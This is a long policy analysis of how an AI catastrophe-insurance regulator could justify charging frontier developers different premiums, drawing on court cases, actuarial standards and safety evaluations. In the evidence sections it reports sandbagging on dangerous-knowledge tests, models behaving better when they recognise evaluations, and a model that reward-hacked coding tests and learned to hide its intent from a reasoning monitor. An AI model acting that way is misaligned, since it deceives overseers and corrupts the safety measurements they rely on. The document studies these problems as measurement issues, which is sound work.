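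The banks kept suing over their contributions for later years. In December 2023 the General Court annulled Landesbank's contribution for 2021, this time because the SRB hadn't adequately explained how it had set the total for all the banks. An AI regulator could likewise explain why B should pay twice A's rate and still have its order annulled because it couldn't explain the $120 million total they shared. The General Court's *Norddeutsche Landesbank* (2024), from July of that year, concerned another German bank's contribution for 2021 and raised equal treatment as well as the duty to give reasons. These lawsuits concern past contributions, since the fund reached its target at the end of 2023 and the SRB collected no regular contributions in 2024.

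### When a bill depends on rivals' secrets

Frontier developers would have a worse version of this problem because there are so few of them. When a risk group contains hundreds of banks, its boundaries reveal almost nothing about any one bank. But a regulator might sort six developers into three groups of two, according to how often testers got dangerous help from their models. If it announces that the middle group begins at 8 percent, some developer's model probably failed about 8 percent of the time. Rivals may be able to guess whose model it was, and so may a terrorist looking for the one most likely to help.

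With only two developers, B may be able to work out A's secret risk factor from its own bill. B knows that it pays $48 million of a $120 million total, or 40 percent, that it answers one trillion requests, and that the regulator has given it a risk factor of 2. B's size multiplied by its risk factor is 2, which is 40 percent of 5, so A's figure must be 3. If B has read that A answers about three trillion requests, it can work out that A's risk factor is 1. With six developers, B could calculate only the combined figure for the other five, though it might make good guesses about each from their published sales.

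A regulator could avoid part of this problem by rating developers against a fixed standard, so that B could check its own rating without seeing A's. The FDIC's scorecard rates large banks this way, and their capital scores don't depend on what other banks hold. But if the regulator had to collect a fixed total, B's bill would still depend on A's business. The table shows what B would owe if A's requests fell from three trillion to two trillion while B's stayed at one trillion.

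| Rule | B's bill before | B's bill after | Total collected after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat rate, fixed total | $30 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| B pays double A's rate, fixed total | $48 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| B pays double A's rate, both rates set in advance | $48 million | $48 million | $96 million |

Under a flat rate, B's bill also depends on its rivals. As long as the total to be collected is fixed, B can't check its bill without knowing how many requests they answered. That number is less sensitive than a safety rating, and the regulator could publish the industry's total number of requests without naming anyone. Setting the rates in advance removes the dependence, but the backstop then collects $24 million less than it expected. A government that can borrow could probably accept the shortfall and correct the rates the following year.

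Even with a fixed standard, a court can't settle a claim of unequal treatment without rivals' data. If B suspects that A failed the same test and got no surcharge, someone has to look at A's results. The European compromise was meant for an agency that oversaw enough banks to keep each one's data anonymous. With only a handful of developers, the regulator would probably have to show A's results to B's lawyers in confidence instead.

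### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but wouldn't allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

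The formal designations followed in March under two different laws. According to Anthropic's brief to the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026), the company challenged one designation there and the other in California, where a judge temporarily blocked it on March 26. The government appealed that order. On August 27, the same judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The only written justification was a four-page memo dated March 2, which was after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also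 conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

That concession matters for premiums because it was about relative risk. Even if the memo's warnings about hidden biases and unpredictable behavior were correct, they would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too. Once the government gave up the claim that Anthropic had special access to its models, the company differed from its competitors only in that officials said they didn't trust it. An AI regulator that justified a surcharge on B by listing the general dangers of frontier models would likewise fail to show that B was riskier than its competitors.

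The California court found that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticizing the government in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and the official who wrote the memo had complained in it of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials also hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the formal decision, the same official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The court also held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand.

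On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The parties had also disputed whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The California court had given little weight to what seem to be the same incidents. In one, a health agency had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. In the other, Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it had no objection to how the military had used its model.

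The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after its chief executive published a long article calling for safeguards in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused a term it considered essential, so the majority concluded that the refusal, not the criticism, was the cause. The California court noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and that supply-chain risk came up only after the dispute became public.

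The courts also differed on who had to prove what. Katsas required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion. In California, once Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial part of the motive, the government had to prove it would have done the same thing anyway. The California case also covered more, including Trump's order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The government relied on such differences when it told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

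Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorize the designation, so she didn't address the First Amendment claim. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, its petition argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

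### A surcharge that looks like punishment

Suppose B refuses to admit outside testers and publicly calls the regulator incompetent, and a month later the regulator doubles B's premium. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the refusal could lawfully justify the increase despite the criticism, because outside testing affects how well anyone can judge B's risk, whatever B's opinions are. But B would have a much better case if the regulator had known about the refusal for two years and raised the premium only after the criticism.

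A regulator could protect itself by publishing its standard before any quarrel begins and rating every developer on the same date. If the published rule doubles the rate of any developer that refuses outside testers, B's bill has little to do with its criticism. The regulator would also have to act as if it believed its own rating. It would look odd for an official to surcharge B as the most dangerous developer while privately offering to drop the surcharge in return for B's support on an unrelated issue.

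The risk that officials could use premiums to punish a developer is one of the better arguments for a uniform rate. Under a flat rate, an official who dislikes one developer can't raise its bill without raising the others' too. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to drop it, so politics could plausibly influence a developer's rating. A published formula gives much of the same protection, but only if officials can't easily adjust the result. Discretion like the FDIC's over large banks' scores would be riskier with six developers, because every adjustment would apply to one well-known company.

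The government would probably get less deference on a premium than it did in Washington, where the majority was reviewing a judgment about military systems. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited an active military conflict and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, compared this with "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If that potential loss didn't justify a suspension, an $18 million surcharge might not either, even without a war.

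### What decided each case

Landesbank won because the SRB had explained its charge inadequately, and the Court of Justice left the method of ranking banks in place. If the SRB had given the bank the boundaries of the risk groups, the court might have upheld the same charge. In the flood case, Papillion's decision so far rested on weighing the harm of keeping the new rates against the harm of blocking them, not on the ranking or the explanation. The states' objections to the models are still undecided.

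In the Anthropic cases, each court asked whether the government's stated reason was its real one and whether the facts supported it. The California court rejected the explanation largely because the government gave no sound reason to consider Anthropic's models riskier than its competitors'. The appeals court accepted it because the majority thought it was based on specific incidents. A regulator that wanted to charge B more than A would therefore need an explanation that B could understand and evidence of something about B that wasn't equally true of A.

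## What evidence could show that one developer is riskier than another?

A regulator with no losses to compare can still examine how developers build, test and guard their models. American actuaries have a written standard for deciding when traits like these may affect a premium, and it does not require a record of losses.

### What an actuary has to show

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) guides actuaries who sort customers into risk classes for private insurers or government programs. An actuary should choose traits related to expected costs, and can demonstrate the relationship by showing that variation in "actual or reasonably anticipated experience correlates to the risk characteristic". The words "reasonably anticipated" matter most for AI, because there is no actual experience of AI catastrophes. Actuaries may rely on expert opinion, and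 they don't have to prove that the trait causes the losses. Sometimes they may simply infer the link, as in the standard's example that drivers with badly impaired, uncorrected vision are more dangerous.

Two other parts of the standard are harder to satisfy. Rates are fair if differences between them reflect "material differences in expected cost", so an actuary needs some idea of how much a trait raises or lowers that cost. Traits should also be objective, meaning that anyone can readily verify them and customers can't easily manipulate them. The standard counts "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" as objective, but not "blindness". By the same reasoning, "a careful developer" is not an objective description, though "a developer that gave outside testers four weeks with the model before release" might be.

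The Actuarial Standards Board proposed a new version of its 2005 standard in 2024. The draft, *Risk Classification*, calls for a rational explanation that the link between a trait and risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". It would also expressly let actuaries choose traits by professional judgment when they lack clear evidence. The board still listed it as a draft in mid-2026, so the 2005 standard applies.

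The standard applies to actuaries and doesn't bind courts, but some laws use similar language. The American Academy of Actuaries describes state laws that let insurers consider a customer's travel plans only if the practice has an actuarial basis, such as a link to "actual or reasonably expected experience". An expert's opinion could therefore help justify charging developer B more than developer A, as long as it concerns a specific trait and explains how that trait affects losses.

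Any proposed trait can be judged by whether it tracks the risk of a catastrophe, whether another assessor would get the same result, whether a developer can game it, and whether a regulator could show all this to a court. How well a score based on the trait tracks risk is called its validity, expressed as the correlation between the score and the true risk. Nobody can measure that correlation for AI catastrophes, but under the usual assumptions of test theory, it can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two assessors' scores. If their scores correlate at 0.5, neither assessor's scores can correlate with the true risk at more than about 0.71.

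### Computing power, use and capability

Computing power is the easiest trait to verify. A large training run leaves records of chips, electricity and cloud contracts, so two auditors should reach similar totals. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

That threshold may help decide which companies need cover, but computing power is a poor way to compare companies above it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power. A premium proportional to computing power would then be an eighth as large for an equally dangerous model.

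The number of requests is more closely related to how people come to harm, but counting requests gives a question about soup the same weight as an instruction to an agent that runs a power company's software. Counting only customers' requests would also miss models that a developer uses internally. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that such a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. A loss of control could begin during this internal use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes a pilot assessment of this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It studied all four over the same month, which is a useful precedent for a regulator that wants comparable evidence.

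Capability matters more directly, since a model that can't help anyone make a virus doesn't need a filter to block such help. But capability scores depend on how developers prepare for the tests. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the second explanation is right, a premium based on the index would charge those developers for test preparation.

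A premium based on capability would also reward a developer for hiding what its model can do. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be prompted to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. A regulator would need testers who can retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, and even they might miss some.

These three measures are better suited to the exposure base than to comparing how careful developers are. If developers A and B have equally capable models and answer the same number of requests, any difference in risk between them has to come from something else.

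### Safeguards that an inspector can check

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, but only A runs a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. A's model is then less useful to a terrorist. A regulator can conclude this without waiting for an epidemic, just as an actuary can conclude without crash statistics that drivers who can't see the road are riskier.

Similar reasoning applies to a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. Someone who steals the weights also escapes the developer's filters. RAND researchers proposed five levels of security for weights in 2024, from one that stops amateurs to one that might withstand the best-equipped states. Inspectors could check many of the measures at each level and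 hire hackers to try to get past them.

Inspectors would also have to check that a safeguard works everywhere it should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of this kind. A blog post on the company's disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says a gap in its filters lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed. During those months, a certificate stating that the company had filters would have been accurate despite the gap.

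If a filter stops 90 percent of dangerous help in the chats it covers, but a tenth of chats bypass it, 19 percent of the dangerous help gets through instead of 10 percent. The figure could be lower if only vetted contractors can bypass the filter, or much higher if attackers find a way around it. An objective trait would therefore specify the share of chats that the filter covered, as shown by system logs, and not just whether a filter existed.

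This evidence is the most likely to persuade a court that one developer is riskier than another in a particular way, and the developers may not dispute the facts. It is much less useful for deciding how much their premiums should differ.

### What experts think safeguards are worth

The best-known attempt to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk concerns biological attacks and accidents involving AI. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. It asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates assuming that language models had reached certain abilities, and again assuming that society had taken precautions.

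| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| Models reach the specified abilities | 1.5% |
| Models reach them, but with safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | about 0.4% |

One of the specified abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The safeguards were keeping models proprietary and protecting them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In DNA screening, companies that sell synthetic genetic material check customers' orders for dangerous sequences.

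A regulator couldn't use these medians to set a discount for a developer. Subtracting them suggests that the abilities add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk and the precautions remove 1.1. But the estimate of 0.4 percent combines precautions by AI developers and DNA suppliers, so it doesn't show how much each group reduces the risk. Subtracting medians is also unreliable, because the expert in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the next. And a premium depends on the mean, not the median.

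The study also covered precautions across the whole industry. If A protects its models and B doesn't, a terrorist can switch to B. The chance of an epidemic might hardly change, but A's model would be less likely to have helped cause it, and B's more likely. That would justify giving A a smaller share of the premium even if A's safeguards did little to make the country safer.

Most of the experts didn't expect a model to match the virologists before 2030. When the institute then arranged for current models to take the test, OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level. The experts could be wrong about the pace of AI and right about the value of a filter, but their error is a reason to treat the 0.4 percent as a rough guess.

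A model's score on a written test also may not show how much it would help someone in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site gave 153 novices a series of tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Some could use language models, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5 percent of those with language models and 7 percent of those without them completed the core tasks, which is no clear difference. The people using models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

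The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. The actuarial standard allows expert opinion, but a regulator shouldn't assume that the people who know most about viruses will give the best probabilities. After seeing the results, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak.

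The participants also expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future version of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. A regulator needs estimates like this to connect a test result with the risk of catastrophe, and in this one the risk grows much less than the test result. A regulator that charged B five times as much because its model scored five times as badly would be assuming a much larger increase in risk than these forecasters expected. Their estimate doesn't compare competing developers, though, and a fivefold result would probably also mean that AI in general had become more dangerous.

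Learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts brought the participants' estimates noticeably closer together. Months of debate in the institute's 2022 tournament had not done that. A regulator with a small research budget might therefore learn more by funding an experiment than by holding another hearing.

### Tests as a substitute for claims

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data". Four of them work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if the market for AI insurance grew, and others work for established insurers and brokers. Still, they are right that a test can partly replace claims data for ordinary AI agents. If an agent handles 1,000 simulated refund requests and wrongly pays out $50 in 12 of them, the expected loss is 60 cents a request.

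They treat catastrophes separately and expect them to need special institutions. A test of catastrophic misuse can produce only one step toward a loss. If a red team, a group hired to attack a system, gets a model to explain how to grow a virus, someone would still have to obtain the materials, grow the virus and release it.

Even that one step is hard to compare because attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt to get dangerous help succeeds 5 percent of the time with A's model and 10 percent with B's, which makes B look twice as risky. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once against A and a 99.5 percent chance against B, so the difference almost disappears. If the chances per attempt are 0.01 and 0.02 percent, the same attacker has about a 0.5 percent chance against A and a 1 percent chance against B, so B is still twice as risky.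 The ratio between two test scores therefore reflects the ratio between the risks more closely when both developers have strong defenses.

Strong defenses are also the hardest to compare. If a red team fails 1,000 times in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, so two developers with perfect results could have very different true rates. Capability tests have the opposite problem, because the best models get nearly everything right. The blog post on Anthropic's August report says that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point. METR's researchers have had similar trouble. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

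Another assessor could repeat a test if both used the same prompts, tools, time and version of the model. But red teams usually choose their own methods, and a skilled team may find flaws in a day that another team would miss in a month. A regulator should therefore have the same team attack every developer's model, or have two teams attack each. To measure how well two teams agree, it could have them attack older models as well as current ones. With only six developers, an observed correlation of 0.7 between the teams' scores would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.96, which is too wide to be much use. With 60 model versions, the interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.81.

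Models may also behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from records of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Current models are more capable and could well be better at it.

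Models that recognize tests and behave better in them could produce a false ranking of two developers. Suppose both developers' models try to get around their restrictions in 4 percent of ordinary tasks. If A's model recognizes three quarters of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, while B's recognizes none, testers will measure a rate of 1 percent for A and 4 percent for B. B would look four times as dangerous because its model was worse at recognizing tests. The problem is most serious for evidence about loss of control, which depends on how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. It matters less for a filter that runs as a separate program and treats a tester's request like anyone else's.

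Penalizing a bad score can also make the score a less reliable measure. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an example in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making its code pass the tests without solving the problem. When they penalized it for revealing in its written reasoning that it meant to cheat, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Anyone counting only open admissions would have thought the model had become more honest. If a regulator raised premiums for developers whose models wrote about cheating, developers would have a reason to train their models to stop writing about it.

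### Incidents and near misses

Incidents have an advantage over tests because they happen in real use. They are also the evidence that the public and the courts are most likely to understand. But the number a developer reports depends on both how many incidents it has and how hard it looks for them.

Suppose one developer has ten serious incidents and detects 80 percent of them, while another has thirty and detects 20 percent. If both report every incident they detect, the first will report eight and the second six, so premiums based on reports would be higher for the safer developer. The regulator could reduce this problem by having outsiders search a random sample of each developer's records, using the same method for all. It could also penalize developers more for incidents they hid than for those they disclosed.

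Anthropic's missing filters would be a near miss under most definitions. The company found the gap and disclosed it. Another developer might have a similar gap that it hasn't found or hasn't disclosed. If an insurer charged Anthropic more than that developer because of the disclosure, the less risky developer would pay the higher premium.

The same applies to a developer's own opinion of its risks. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and made the change to reflect uncertainty. If raising the rating one step had added $10 million to its premiums, a company in that position would probably have left it unchanged.

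Near misses also vary in how close they came to disaster. When a nuclear plant has a serious fault, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculate the chance that the fault would have led to core damage, given the backup systems that still worked. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. The commission later put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at about 6 in 1,000, which made the incident one of the most serious near misses on record.

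The calculation depends on a detailed model of how each part of a reactor can fail. For a biological attack, an analyst could attempt a similar calculation by estimating how many people used an unfiltered model, how many of them might have wanted a weapon, and what else they would have needed. For a loss of control, nobody has an agreed list of the steps that lead from an agent evading a restriction to an agent causing a disaster. A regulator that searched every developer's records the same way could compare rates of evasion, but it couldn't yet say that twice as many evasions meant twice the danger.

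### Grades for whole companies

A regulator might try to avoid this work by using a published rating. The most prominent is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

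The overall grade covers areas such as present-day harms, governance and how much a company publishes, so it isn't an estimate of catastrophic risk. A developer could improve its grade by releasing more documents without making its models any safer. The area closest to what a backstop would cover is existential safety. No company scored above a D in it, so the leading companies' better overall grades came from other areas.

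Averaging makes such grades look more precise than the individual judgments behind them. If any two reviewers' grades correlated at only 0.5, the average of eight reviewers would still correlate at about 0.89 with the average of eight others chosen the same way. But averaging reduces only the errors that reviewers don't share. If all of them give credit for long safety reports, or know one company's staff better than another's, a second panel would repeat the error. The headline grades don't show how far reviewers disagreed, and a difference between a C+ and a C could depend on who was on the panel.

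An index like this could help a regulator decide what to inspect, because it collects claims that someone can check. But a developer could easily challenge a surcharge based on the index by objecting that the panel never saw the developer's systems, that publicity raises the grade, and that the group that ran the exercise has its own views on how AI companies should behave. The wider gap between a C+ and a D is more likely to reflect a real difference, but a regulator would do better to cite the specific practices that produced it.

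### What developers say about themselves

Much of the evidence about safeguards, tests and incidents comes from the developer. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report acknowledging that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

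According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company reaches when progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

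METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) took a milder view of the danger. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its criticism concerned the pace of research. Still, if premiums had jumped when a developer reported a factor of 2, Anthropic's premium would have depended on how the company chose to describe a factor of 1.97.

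METR could correct the public account only because Anthropic had let it see the private one, and readers can't fully check the correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a believable reason that would apply to any developer with valuable research. But a regulator would struggle to defend a premium using evidence it couldn't share even in confidence.

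The main estimate was also uncertain for reasons unrelated to secrecy. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the historical one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR's staff weren't unanimous. If a well-informed team can't agree on how fast one company is progressing, a regulator shouldn't treat small differences between two companies as real.

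METR's other reviews of Anthropic reached varied conclusions. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. A regulator therefore can't assume that one good report from a developer means its others are equally good.

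Outside reviews also differ in how much information the reviewers get. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But "reviewed by METR" could describe either this light review or the November assessment, which drew on eleven weeks of interviews and internal data. A regulator that gave a discount for outside review would have to specify which kind it meant.

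Anthropic's record of known faults is long partly because it has let outsiders look. A rival that published less and let no outsiders in would have fewer known faults, and a regulator that compared known faults would reward it. The remedy is to examine every developer equally closely. According to Bot Mutiny, the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Doing the same at six developers would take a little over three person-years, which would cost very little compared with a premium of $120 million. Testing the unreleased models, which METR didn't do, would add to the cost. A regulator could also demand documents that METR had to request. Congress has a similar power, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants it to subpoena the evidence from Anthropic.

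### Comparisons a regulator could support now

The evidence available in late 2026 supports some comparisons between developers but not others. In the examples below, developers A and B have equally capable models.

| What the regulator knows | What it could reasonably conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Logs show that A's filter against biological weapons covers all chats, and B has no filter | B's models are riskier for biological misuse |
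| The same red team gets dangerous help 10 times in 1,000 attempts from A's model and 60 times from B's | B's defenses against that kind of misuse are weaker for now |
| B publishes its weights and A keeps its own secure | B has less control over misuse of its model |
| A admits outside testers and B refuses | B's risk is harder to judge, though it may not be higher |
| A reports 12 near misses and B reports 4 | Nothing, until someone has searched both companies' records in the same way |
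| A has a C+ in a published index and B has a C | Nothing |
| A's model shows fewer signs of deception in tests | Little, because A's model may be better at recognizing tests |

In the second row, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of B's failures to A's runs from about 3 to 12, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The result would still apply only to the versions tested, and an attacker who can try repeatedly might find A's model almost as helpful as B's.

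The first three conclusions are about misuse. To say that B is riskier overall, the regulator also has to judge that A isn't worse in some other way, such as by giving its models more freedom inside the company. The regulator can look for signs of that. If it finds none, it could rely, under the actuarial standard, on expert opinion that the known difference is the one that matters. No comparable evidence yet exists for ranking developers by the risk of losing control. For misuse, a regulator can often defend a conclusion about which developer is riskier, but how much riskier is still a matter of judgment.

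## Which pricing rules could be defended with evidence this weak?

A regulator can often tell which of two developers has better defenses against misuse, but it has little evidence of how much the difference is worth. Some pricing rules need only that ranking, while others rely on experts, investors or the developers themselves to estimate what the difference is worth.

### One rate, with conditions for cover

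The simplest rule charges every developer the same rate per request but covers only those that meet minimum safety conditions. Insurers already set such conditions where they can't price a risk well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which makes employees confirm a login in a second way. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protections against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads.

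Making safeguards a condition of cover fixes the worst flaw of a flat rate. In the earlier example, six developers each had an expected loss of $60 million, but none had enough reason to buy a $20 million safeguard that would halve it. If the regulator requires the safeguard and the law makes cover compulsory, all six buy it and the country gains $60 million a year. The regulator only has to believe that the safeguard prevents at least a third of the losses, so it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 40 percent or 60.

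Unlike the split of a fixed bill, though, that judgment depends on the disputed level of risk. If each developer's expected loss were $6 million, the same safeguard would save $3 million and cost $20 million. A regulator should therefore reserve conditions for safeguards that are cheap or would be worth buying even on a fairly low estimate of the risk.

A developer that already meets the conditions gains almost nothing by exceeding them, but it pays more if it answers more requests. Trout argues that even crude charges based on business scale could be useful, because competition may be pushing developers to release products too fast and too widely.

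A developer that fails a condition would lose its coverage, and the law would then have to stop it from releasing its models, since otherwise the government would still end up paying for a catastrophe. A regulator might hesitate to shut down a large company over a missed audit, and a court would be more willing to suspend such an order than an $18 million surcharge. But the conditions apply to every developer, so none can complain of being ranked. A developer would be most likely to object that it had reached the same level of safety by another method. The regulator could avoid much of that dispute by requiring a result, such as stopping a given share of test attacks, and letting developers choose how to achieve it.

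### How wide should the bands be?

A second rule sorts developers into a few bands with slightly different rates. The width of the bands should depend on how well the regulator's safety score tracks the true risk. If the relationship is roughly linear, then for a developer whose score is one standard deviation safer than average,

justified discount = validity of the score × standard deviation of the true risks

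Suppose developers' true risks vary around the average with a standard deviation of 40 percent, and the score has a validity of 0.3. A developer that scores one standard deviation safer than average should get a 12 percent discount. A 40 percent discount would be too large, because most of the developer's good score probably comes from luck or errors in the assessment.

| Validity | Justified discount | Typical error that remains | A discount beats a flat rate if it is below |
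| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 32% | 48% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 80% |

A flat rate is the most accurate rule only if the score has no validity. But at a validity of 0.3, using the score at best reduces the typical error in a premium from 40 percent of the average premium to 38 percent. A regulator that gave the full 40 percent discount with so weak a score would increase the typical error to 47 percent, which is worse than a flat rate.

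The last column may matter most in court. Any discount gives a lower average squared error than none if it is less than twice the justified one. A regulator that takes 12 percent off therefore needs good reasons to think that its score's validity is above 0.15, not proof that it is 0.3.

Narrow bands give developers less incentive to become safer. If the validity is 0.3, a developer that truly becomes one standard deviation safer can expect its score to improve by only 0.3 standard deviations. It would save 3.6 percent on average, or about $2 million on a $60 million premium, but the actual saving could be smaller.

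Published credits for named safeguards make the reward more certain. Trout and colleagues recommend a rating schedule for AI agents modeled on the one fire insurers use for towns. A schedule for frontier developers might take 6 percent off the premium for a filter that covers every chat, as confirmed by system logs, 4 percent for giving outside testers a month with each model before release, and 2 percent for passing a test of how well the company protects its model weights. On a $60 million premium, these credits are worth $3.6 million, $2.4 million and $1.2 million. Credits of that size could pay for better logs or a team of testers, but not for the $20 million safeguard, which the regulator would have to require instead.

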